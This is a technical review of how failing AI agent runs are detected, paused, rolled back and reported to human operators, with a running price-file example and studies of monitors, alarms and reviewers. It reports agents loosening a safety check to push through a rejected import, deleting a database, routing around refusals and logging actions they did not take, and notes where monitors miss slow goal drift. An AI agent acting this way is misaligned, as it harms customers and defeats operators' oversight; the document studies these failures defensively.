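### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A detector can also appear to predict failure by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two Django bugs that an agent tried to fix ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on the first bug and only once on the second.

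Suppose a detector uses no data from the runs and gives every attempt at the first bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 81 pairs, the success does in one, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90. Among attempts at the same bug, all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5 and an operator could not use the detector to decide which attempt to stop.

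Large tests have the same weakness, because very few of their comparisons are between runs of the same task. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues examined several collections in which agents had attempted each task repeatedly, and found that more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute the AUROC came from different tasks or different models. On 80,036 coding runs, a detector given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945, higher than most published monitors.

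EarlyEval, a published monitor that predicts failure early, had an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken a single step, when it could only be judging the task. When the researchers compared only successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, EarlyEval scored between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. Dubey's monitor reached 0.55 to 0.57 in this comparison, but only late in the run.

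The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two open models, using at most the first ten turns. It did little better, with an average AUROC within tasks of about 0.51. This makes the 0.787 from Naagarajan and Streif harder to interpret, because they pooled different tasks and their detector may partly have been recognizing hard requests. A comparison within tasks would help settle this. The two results don't contradict each other, since Naagarajan and Streif used a different method and read whole runs.

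Failures become easier to recognize as a run goes on, at least for weaker models. In one set of coding runs by Llama 3 models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another collection, which covered 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Many detector studies use small, unreliable models because those models fail often, so their results may overstate how well detectors work on the models that companies deploy.

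EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also used recorded runs to estimate how good a monitor must be for stopping runs early to increase the number of tasks solved. On 250 coding tasks, a monitor acting at turn five needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. The early monitors they evaluated reached 0.50 to 0.55.

Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful for saving money. With a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and cost solved 162, while trying them in turn solved 53.

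Monitors could still prevent harm, despite both results. The calculation counts only solved tasks, so stopping an agent before it deletes a database doesn't improve the result. Comparing runs within tasks is also a strict test, because it leaves out every task that the agent always solves or always fails, and only 22% to 41% of tasks in these collections had both outcomes. If an agent damaged a database every time it attempted a certain task, catching the damage every time would not raise the monitor's score.

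### Injected and natural errors

Natural failures are slow to collect and hard to label, so researchers often inject errors. *Aegis*, for example, takes successful runs, made with the model's randomness switched off, and inserts mistakes, so researchers know what caused any later failure.

Injected errors can be easier to detect because they tend to be abrupt. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. A crude change to the code may stop a service from starting, while a small defect lets it keep running as the damage spreads. Dubey's monitor caught most abrupt changes of goal, but no monitor of its kind that Dubey tested caught slow drift away from a goal.

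Natural errors also come from the model itself. Many of those that Wang and colleagues traced began as an ordinary-looking decision or an invented fact, which a monitor trained on the same model's healthy runs may not flag as unusual. On Dubey's small set of natural runs, with only 11 failures, the behavioural monitors had AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42, so they tended to score healthy runs as more suspicious than failing ones. Some injected errors, such as a plausible but wrong document in a tool result, are also very hard to detect.

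Injection also makes delay harder to measure. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, put false tool results into 1,191 runs of customer-service agents. In one type of test, the booking system reports that it has changed a flight when it hasn't. The agent makes its first mistake when it relies on the report, which may be several steps after receiving it, so a test that measures delay from the injection will overstate it.

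Evidence against a false result may reach an agent only after it has used that result. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. Only 17 of these agents had received the evidence before they first used the affected information. The other 27 had not, so they shouldn't be counted as having ignored it. He and colleagues found that automated analysis could recognize that an agent had relied on a false result but could not reliably identify the step where it first did so.

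### A minimum test

Before relying on a detector, an operator could ask for a test that meets five conditions:

1. It compares the detector with run length. A rule that uses only the number of steps so far should have the same false alarm rate and clearly detect fewer failures. Both should make their predictions after a fixed number of steps. A checkpoint such as "25% of the way through" reveals the final length, which nobody knows during a run.
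2. It holds out whole tasks, so that the detector hasn't seen other attempts at them. Some tasks should also have both successful and failed runs, because a detector can judge the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks. In the study by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, a predictor that read only the bug report and the project's name scored about 0.6 on tasks it had never seen.
3. It uses natural failures. These take time to collect, since an agent that fails in 2% of runs needs about 2,500 runs to produce 50 failures. Injected errors can fill gaps, but their results belong in a separate table.
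4. The operator recalibrates the detector on healthy runs from their own deployment and tests it on other runs from the same deployment. A threshold set for one model can fail on another, as Dubey's did.
5. It reports the number of alarms per healthy run and how many healthy runs it included. At 0.17 alarms per healthy run, a company with 500 healthy runs a day would have to deal with about 85 false alarms daily.

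## How can a cascade be stopped and its damage repaired?

Even an accurate alarm repairs nothing, and what can still be repaired depends on how far the cascade has gone. Until the price-file agent imports anything, blocking one request is enough. Once it has emailed 400 customers, the shop can only write to them again. There are five main ways to intervene, listed here by when they act:

| Intervention | What it needs | What it costs | When it fails |
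|---|---|---|---|
| Check before a state-changing action | A way to recognize such actions, and a rule or person to check them | A delay at each one | The reviewer approves without looking, or relies on the agent's own description |
| Pause after an alarm | A harness that can suspend a run | Time, plus the work if nobody resumes the run | The harm came before the alarm |
| Removal of the false belief | A correct diagnosis, backed by evidence from outside the agent | The work of finding every copy | A copy survives in a plan, file or summary |
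| Return to a checkpoint | Saved states of the agent and its environment | Storage, and any correct work done since | The saved state already contains the error, or the effects lie outside it |
| Compensation | A record of what happened and whom it affected | Money, goodwill and further actions | Nothing can offset the harm, or the correction is also wrong |

### Checking an action before it happens

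Checking an action before it changes state makes errors easier to correct, because there is nothing to undo yet. These checks also don't have to interrupt the agent often. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that state-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of the steps in runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks.

They also tried to measure how much these steps matter. For each run, they counted the state-changing actions and compared the number with that of a successful run of the same task. They did the same for steps that only gather information. A logistic regression then estimated how much each extra or missing step reduced the odds of success. The ranges cover three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking):

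| One step too many or too few | Airline: odds of success fall by | Shop: odds of success fall by |
|---|---|---|
| State-changing action | 87–96% | 55–92% |
| Any other step | 4–19% | 1–9% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the airline and the shop.) Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 55% would lower its chance of success to 64%, and cutting them by 96% would lower it to 14%.

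This contrast arises partly because τ-bench grades the final database, which an unnecessary search can't spoil but an unnecessary cancellation almost always does. The measure also counts actions regardless of their content, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking in place of the right one has a deviation of zero. The regression therefore supports guarding state-changing actions, but it doesn't show that mistakes in other steps are harmless. The price-file agent's root error, for example, was a misreading that changed nothing outside the agent until later steps acted on it.

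SABER uses a second model to examine each of the agent's actions before it runs. If the action would change something, SABER adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the agent's context, describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also stores summaries of earlier parts of the conversation and retrieves only those most relevant to the user's latest message. In one example, a passenger with a basic economy ticket asks to change a flight, which the airline's rules forbid. Without SABER, the agent cancels the booking instead. With SABER, the passenger is told about the cancellation first and can refuse it.

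The table shows the share of tasks solved without and with SABER:

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Shop, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
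| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% → 45.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The corrected rows are more informative because many of the original tasks contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, reports known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. On the corrected versions, Qwen3-Thinking gained 20 and 11 percentage points. The other two models gained two to eight points, except that Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks.

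The reminder is useful even when nobody is available to confirm anything. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking solved 58% without either safeguard, 68% with the reminder, 69% with confirmation and 79% with both. On the shop tasks, each safeguard did better alone (about 81%) than the two did together (78%). The software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified have no user to ask, so Cuadron and colleagues could apply only the reminder. The gain was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

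The confirmation results are probably optimistic because Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer. A simulated customer doesn't get tired of confirmation requests, but a person who has approved fifty may stop reading them. SABER also checks only once, so the agent's next action after the user's reply runs unchecked, even if the agent has replaced one bad action with another.

A confirmation request also has to show what the action will do. An operator would probably approve "import the supplier's new prices", but not "raise the kettle from $19.99 to $1,999". The agent's own description may not reveal the error, because the agent has treated the wrong prices as correct. A program can compare the import with the live database and list the largest changes.

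### Pausing after an alarm

If an alarm goes off, the harness can hold the agent's next tool call while a person or another program investigates. The run's state stays intact, so a false alarm does no harm beyond a delay, unless a login expires or the work is urgent. A pause can't help when the first warning is the harmful action itself, as with the deletion at PocketOS.

Ending the run has a greater downside because some agents would have recovered. Rahman and colleagues studied roughly 1,120 runs with an identifiable first mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. Stopping all of these runs at the first mistake would have lost about 340 solved tasks.

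Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm that the other runs would do. Let R be the chance that a run recovers, V the value of a solved task, and H the average cost of letting a run continue if it then fails, including any damage. If a stopped run costs nothing further but leaves the task unsolved, stopping is better on average when:

(1 − R) × H > R × V

For a task worth $10, the recovery rates from those runs give these thresholds:

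| Kind of run | Recovery after a first mistake | Stop if a continued failure would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30.5% | $4.39 |
| Software engineering | 72% | $25.71 |
| Computer use | 19% | $2.35 |

A software agent working in a separate copy of the code can do little damage, so an operator should usually let it continue. An agent with access to a customer database can easily exceed any of these thresholds.

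A real alarm usually comes after the first mistake. By then, the agents that recover quickly have already done so, and the rest are less likely to recover. False alarms raise the success rate among runs that set off the alarm, because most healthy runs would have succeeded. Operators therefore need to know how often runs succeed after setting off the alarm they use, which they can measure by letting some of those runs continue in a test environment.

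### Removing the false belief

If an agent resumes after a pause with the same false belief, it is likely to make the same kind of mistake again. This is why retrying and replanning often fail. The price-file agent retried the rejected import at step 6, then replanned at step 7 by loosening the price check. The new plan was sensible given the agent's belief that the prices were right, but it made matters worse.

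Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the agent responded to trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. The response removed part of the error in four runs and all of it in none. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to a loop, and the loop came back in another form. Because the sample contains only failed runs, these figures describe unsuccessful responses and can't be used to estimate how often responses work.

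Asking the agent to recheck its work may not be enough either. Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. This summary of their findings comes from *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on harnesses that let only an external check end a step.

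An experiment by Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, shows the value of outside feedback. Their system, also called PIVOT, has the agent write an explicit plan and carry it out. It then looks for the earliest step that the results contradict, keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. It accepts the new version only if it judges it better than the old one. In one condition, the agent had to decide for itself which of the task's requirements it had missed. In the other, it received this information from the benchmark's grading program.

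With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, told which requirements it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Planning purchases | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| GAIA research questions | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

On the shopping tasks, the agent could evidently make nearly all the repairs once it knew what was wrong, but it seldom found that out on its own. The grading program's feedback listed only the missed requirements, not how to meet them. Operators have no such program for real work, so the last column is an upper limit. Gains were smaller on GAIA, where agents usually failed because they had never found the necessary evidence. Those failures had no contradicted step to repair, and searching again with the same tools returned the same results.

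Correcting a belief also means finding every copy of it. The dollar assumption is in the price-file agent's history and in its conversion script, and it may be in a summary or a message to another agent. Copies are easier to find if each stored claim has a note of its source. Wang and colleagues used Claude to pick the safeguard that would have dealt most directly with the error in each of the 95 failed runs. It picked a record of sources most often, in 20 runs. A rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected many of the facts that agents had invented, but not the misread prices, which came from a real file.

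### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint lets an operator discard a false belief together with everything the agent built on it. The harness restores the agent's context from before the error, and the agent continues from there. This works only if the harness saved a state from before the error and somebody knows which saved state is early enough. In the price-file run, a checkpoint from after step 3 would still contain the dollar assumption.

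According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. It would not have helped in the 56 runs with a faulty plan, task description or stopping rule. In the remaining four, the error had also reached state that the agent shared with others. Claude made these judgements from logs, and nobody restored an agent and reran it, so the real numbers could be higher or lower. Even an agent with a sound plan might repeat the mistake from the same starting point.

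#### An experiment with live reruns

Dubey did rerun agents. Two simple programs checked 120 runs for wrong totals and missing tool calls, and flagged 55 that were actually wrong. The harness returned each of these to its last fact-gathering step and continued it with new model calls, three times for each kind of instruction. The control was a plain rerun from the same point, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

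| What the agent received after the return | Runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to recheck its work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check raised the share of tasks solved across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any of them.

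Agents recovered less often when the message also supplied the values (36%) than when it only named the failed check (45%), even though the detailed message contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs. A possible reason is that the shorter message made the agent go through the figures again, but the experiment did not test this. It also didn't compare the two messages directly, and the difference is about five runs, so it may be due to chance. Naming the check was the only method that clearly beat a plain rerun after Dubey corrected for testing five methods.

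The result agrees with PIVOT's, where naming the missed requirements was also enough for most repairs. But the agents in this experiment ran on small models, and a program could check their total. They also worked with mock tools, so a rerun couldn't charge anybody twice.

Returning to a checkpoint also can't repair a broken tool. In a smaller test, Dubey used the statistical monitor's alarms to trigger repairs in 25 live runs with five kinds of introduced failure. Retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent's goal had changed, but none of the other 20. When a tool kept returning bad results, the agent received them again on the retry. When retrying failed, the system handed the problem on and ended the run, which at least saved time. Agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

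#### Actions that happen twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint erases its memory of what it did afterward but doesn't undo the effects of those actions. Suppose an agent pays invoice 118 and then makes an unrelated mistake, so the harness restores a state from before the payment. The payment has already gone through, but the agent's history shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

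Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored under current checkpoint frameworks can repeat payments in this way, and that agent frameworks often keep no record of which actions have already taken effect. A key meant to prevent duplicate payments may not help if the software computes it from the text of the request, because "invoice 118" and "invoice no. 118" would produce two different keys and the invoice would be paid twice.

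The harness can prevent this by keeping a record of committed actions that it never rolls back:

1. Before a state-changing action, it writes down what it is about to do, identified by something stable such as the invoice number.
2. When the reply arrives, it adds the result.
3. After restoring a checkpoint, it gives the agent every entry made since then, and refuses any request that would repeat one.

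If the harness crashes between the first two steps, the record shows an attempt without a result. The payment may or may not have gone through, so the harness has to check with the bank before it tries again. The record also covers only actions that pass through the harness, so if the agent runs a script that makes 50 payments, the record may show only one command.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

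Restoring an earlier state doesn't undo every effect. Compensation means taking a new action to offset the effects that remain, such as issuing a refund or sending a correcting email. It doesn't erase the original action. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight, the airline can rebook the passenger, but the seat may be gone and the fare may have risen.

The operator has to know exactly what happened and to whom, which is another use for the record of committed actions. A person may also have to decide what the company owes. If a customer paid $1,999 for the kettle, the shop can refund the difference or cancel the order, and a program has no obvious way to choose.

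A correction sent too early can do further harm. If the correcting email quotes prices from a database that is still wrong, it would spread the error again, and a third email would be even less credible. The agent that caused the problem is also a poor choice to write the correction while its context still contains the false belief. Sending the correction is a state-changing action, so it needs the same check beforehand as any other. No compensation is adequate for some harms, such as an agent sending a patient's records to a stranger.

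Good evidence on compensation by agents is scarce. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated can't provide any, because almost none of them changed a shared or outside system.

### The sequence in the price-file run

The amount of repair in the price-file run depends on which intervention stops the agent:

| The agent stops | New damage since the previous row | Repair that this adds |
|---|---|---|
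| After step 6, through an alarm | A wrong belief and a wrong script | Correct both |
| Before step 8, through a check on the live import | A loosened price check | Restore the check |
| Before step 9, through a check on the emails | Wrong prices in the live database | Restore the prices and review any orders |
| After step 9 | 400 wrong emails | Send a correction |

The cascade is easiest to repair at step 6, when the CUSUM alarm goes off. The operator pauses the run, reads the supplier's note and sees that the amounts are in cents. The harness then returns the agent to the end of step 2, before it misread the prices, and deletes the script. Going back might not be enough on its own, since the agent had already opened the note when it made the mistake. It would have a reason to look again if it were told that the import failed the database's price check and instructed to recheck how it read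 the file.

If there is no alarm, the next chance to stop the cascade is the request to loosen the price check. The simplest safeguard is to deny the agent permission to change that rule. Another is to compare old and new prices just before the live import.

After step 9, the order of the repairs matters. The operator first stops the agent and restores the price check, so that no more wrong prices can get in. Next, the shop should restore the live prices without touching the orders that have arrived since the backup. Then the operator corrects the script and tests it on a copy of the database. The shop should email the 400 customers only after that, using prices that somebody has compared with the supplier's file. People who ordered at a wrong price need a separate message.

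### Chains that pass between agents

In a team, stopping the agent that made the mistake may come too late, because others have already read its message. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much like the spread of an infection. In each round, an agent that doesn't hold a certain false claim can adopt it from any colleague whose messages it reads. The model has three main quantities:

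- **β** is the chance that a message from an agent that holds the claim causes the reader to adopt it.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in a given round.
- **ρ** measures how densely the agents are connected. If each agent reads messages from the same number of colleagues, ρ is that number.

If k colleagues hold the claim, the chance that a reader adopts it in the next round is:

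1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where messages go to everyone, a β of 0.37 fit the data best. One colleague would therefore convince a reader 37% of the time, and two would succeed 60% of the time. The model treats the two as independent, even if one copied the other.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads faster than it disappears if:

β × ρ > δ

In a team of four in which everyone reads everyone else's messages, ρ is 3 and β × ρ is 1.11. The fitted δ was only 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim on their own. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, this team would stay above the threshold even if agents always dropped the claim. The operator would also have to lower β by stopping false claims before other agents read them.

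Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It can mislead when agents form a strictly one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the threshold predicts no growth, but a false claim can still pass down the chain to the last agent.

The researchers planted a false but plausible notice about a data source in teams built with six common frameworks. In five of the six, including teams with a designated reviewer, every agent ended up using it. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started with an ordinary member reached 10% or 16% of the team. If an operator can check only some messages, the coordinator's should come first.

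Their safeguard sits between the agents and leaves the team's structure unchanged. It works on each message as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those that the system has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the whole message goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
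4. Claims that do neither count as uncertain. Depending on the setting, the safeguard passes them on with a warning, checks only those from influential agents, or checks them all against outside evidence.
5. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradicted claims and lets the rest of the message through.

Xie and colleagues tested this on three frameworks by inserting false claims into messages, some of them worded to seem more credible. The table gives averages over all the tests:

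| Safeguard | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Pass uncertain claims with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, an existing filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

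According to the paper's abstract, the safeguard protects "at least 89%" of runs, but 89% is the average for the fastest setting. In the worst test, it protected 58%. Checking every uncertain claim used almost three times as many tokens as passing such claims with a warning, and raised the share of protected runs by only five percentage points.

Operators should also count usable results, as AGrail shows. It kept the false claim out of most final results, but usually by interrupting the team's work so badly that little of the result was usable. A safeguard that works on single claims avoids much of this because it can remove one sentence and keep the others.

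Blocking or returning messages was essential. When the researchers removed this step but kept the detection, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard. This version also used 34,991 tokens, compared with 7,365 for the full team without protection, so most of the extra computation was wasted.

The safeguard depends heavily on what it treats as confirmed. In the tests, it could use a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but few operators will have one that covers their agents' work. If the shop's system had confirmed that the supplier's prices were in dollars, the safeguard would have sent back any later message that they were in cents.

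## What should operators be told, and when?

Most ways of stopping a cascade depend at some point on a person deciding what to do. After step 6 of the price-file run, a monitor that reports each error separately would have sent the operator two messages about a rejected import. The operator would not have learned from either message that the supplier's amounts are in cents, or that the agent was about to loosen the price check. A single report showing how the errors are connected and what the operator needs to decide would be more useful.

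### Alarm floods

Process plants have long dealt with single faults that set off many alarms. In July 1994, lightning disrupted a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that alarms arrived at more than one every two to three seconds for several hours. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, according to the official report quoted in Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*. At times that morning, operators were "doing nothing but acknowledging alarms".

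The industry has since set limits. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to ABB's summary, the industry guide EEMUA 191 sets targets of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

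These targets give a rough idea of how many agents one person can watch. At a 17% false alarm rate, like that of Dubey's statistical monitor, about 35 healthy runs an hour would produce six false alarms, the operator's whole allowance. The real limit may be lower, because someone supervising agents may have to read an unfamiliar log for each alarm.

Repeated alerts make this worse. By default, *SNAGLINE* sends another alert at every step while a loop or a burst of errors continues. In the run where an agent renamed its own chat account and then waited for 81 turns, it could send 79 alerts about one mistake if each turn counted as the same action. An optional filter suppresses repeats for a set time, but errors that arrive close together don't necessarily share a cause.

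Control rooms also use first-out alarms, which identify the first alarm to go off in a group. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists them (as "first-up alarms") alongside alarm grouping and the suppression of a minor alarm when a more serious one about the same condition goes off. For agents, a first-out alarm is only a place to start looking. In the price-file run, it would point to the rejected import at step 5, but the first mistake was at step 3.

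Operators should also be able to act on an alarm. ISA-18.2, the other main standard, defines an alarm as a condition requiring a timely response, and Siemens (2021) concludes that a condition needing no response shouldn't have an alarm. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. An alert that 400 emails have gone out comes too late if its purpose was to prevent them.

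### A cascade report for the price-file run

After step 6, the report could look like this:

| Item | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision required | Refuse the next action and return the agent to the end of step 2? | Response rules |
| Next action | Loosen the database's price check, which protects every import | The agent's pending request |
| Suspected first mistake | Step 3: the agent took amounts in cents to be dollars | A language model's diagnosis |
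| Confidence | High that the unit is wrong. Moderate that this caused the rejections, because nobody has replayed the run | The evidence for each link |
| Linked errors | Wrong unit (3), wrong script (4), rejected import (5), same import rejected again (6) | Diagnosis and database replies |
| Evidence against the agent's belief | The supplier's note gives all amounts in cents. The kettle sells for $19.99, and the import would make it $1,999 | Supplier's note and live database |
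| Changed so far | One conversion script. No live prices, and no emails sent | Harness's record of actions |
| Can still be undone | Everything, by deleting the script | Harness's record of actions |
| Severity | Grade 2 now, grade 3 if the next action goes ahead | Grading rule |
| Alarm score | 1.6, with a threshold of 1.5 | CUSUM |

The decision comes first because a busy operator may not read much further. The last column separates facts from guesses. The harness can establish what the agent has changed, but the suspected first mistake is a diagnosis, which Rahman and colleagues found models often get wrong. Here the operator can check the diagnosis by opening the supplier's note.

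In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could fill in the harder parts of such a report. They used 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. Each model saw only the history before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and the evidence for it. Organizing the history into a graph of linked evidence usually helped, but none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures. A report should therefore mark an item as unknown if the monitor has no good evidence for it.

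The agent's own summary can't replace the report. After step 6, the price-file agent might write that an outdated limit was blocking a valid import. That would accurately describe what the agent believed, but the belief would be false. People may also accept such an account without checking it. In a study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. The agent's explanation can be useful in a cascade report, but it needs to be labelled as such, and the list of changes should come from the harness.

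### How well people supervise agents

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ran the closest available test of a linked report. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the agent could send an auditor only summary totals, but it had filled the attached file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

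| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

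Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organizing them around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the violation depended on how several steps connected: people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Many cascades involve such connections, so a one-sentence summary of the consequence is probably not enough, and a report to operators should also list the links in order.

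A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. In an earlier test, people recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants often said they trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, as the price-file agent's steps might to someone who hadn't seen the supplier's note.

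Attention also fades quickly after a warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 such defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an alert makes people more careful only for a short time, so operators shouldn't be alerted to a harmless retry.

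People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled a reviewer who tires with each request, rather than observing real reviewers, and found that sending every action for review was less safe than sending fewer.

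It is unclear how well these findings apply to operators at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI oversight use artificial tasks, and that research in real settings is only beginning. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, whereas an operator might see one bad request in hundreds and be much less alert.

### Four levels of response

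A monitor or harness can respond to a possible cascade in four ways:

- **Record:** add it to the log without interrupting anyone.
- **Notify:** send the report to an operator while the agent continues.
- **Pause for approval:** hold the next state-changing action until somebody decides.
- **Halt:** end the run, stop any programs it started and withdraw its access.

A pause makes sense if it prevents more harm on average than it costs. Let p be the chance that the next action is wrong, L the loss it would then cause, q the chance that the reviewer refuses a wrong action, and c the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when:

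p × q × L > c

Suppose a wrong action would cost $100 and a pause costs $5. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile if the probability that the action is wrong is above 11%. Reviewers who saw a display organized around consequences refused 76%, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. A larger possible loss lowers it further.

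The cost c includes legitimate work that an interruption spoils. In *CURA* (2026), an alarm activates a second model, which can send the agent a correction or make it plan again. Of 46 successful runs that would have triggered an alarm, 38 succeeded again when rerun with this system. Two of the eight that failed had received no intervention, so chance explains some of the failures.

Operators rarely know p and L exactly, so a table based on severity and the alarm score is more practical. The one below is only an illustration, like the grading rule it uses:

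| Severity grade, including the next request | No alarm | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record | Record | Record |
| 2 | Record | Record | Notify |
| 3 | Notify | Pause | Pause |
| 4 | Pause | Pause | Halt |

The price-file run is at grade 3 after step 6, and its alarm score is barely above the threshold, so the harness pauses it. Twenty failed attempts to read a file might produce a very strong alarm but would trigger at most a notification. The PocketOS deletion would have required approval even without an alarm, because nobody could undo it through the ordinary interface.

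That deletion was over within seconds, so a notification could not have prevented it. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the clearest display, although they were already looking at the screen. Notifications are suitable when harm develops slowly or can be reversed, but to prevent fast, irreversible harm, the harness must hold the action before it runs.

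A pause also may not stop a script that the agent has already started. This is the main reason to halt a run at grade 4 when the alarm is strong.

Refusing a request may not end the cascade either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the operator only refuses to loosen the price check, the agent might try to write the prices to the database some other way. The refusal should therefore explain that the amounts are in cents. The study also recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

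### Updating the report

The harness should keep one report for each suspected root error and add to it as the chain grows. A further error alone doesn't justify another alert, but the operator needs one if the required response becomes stronger, something can no longer be undone, or a new diagnosis casts doubt on an earlier decision.

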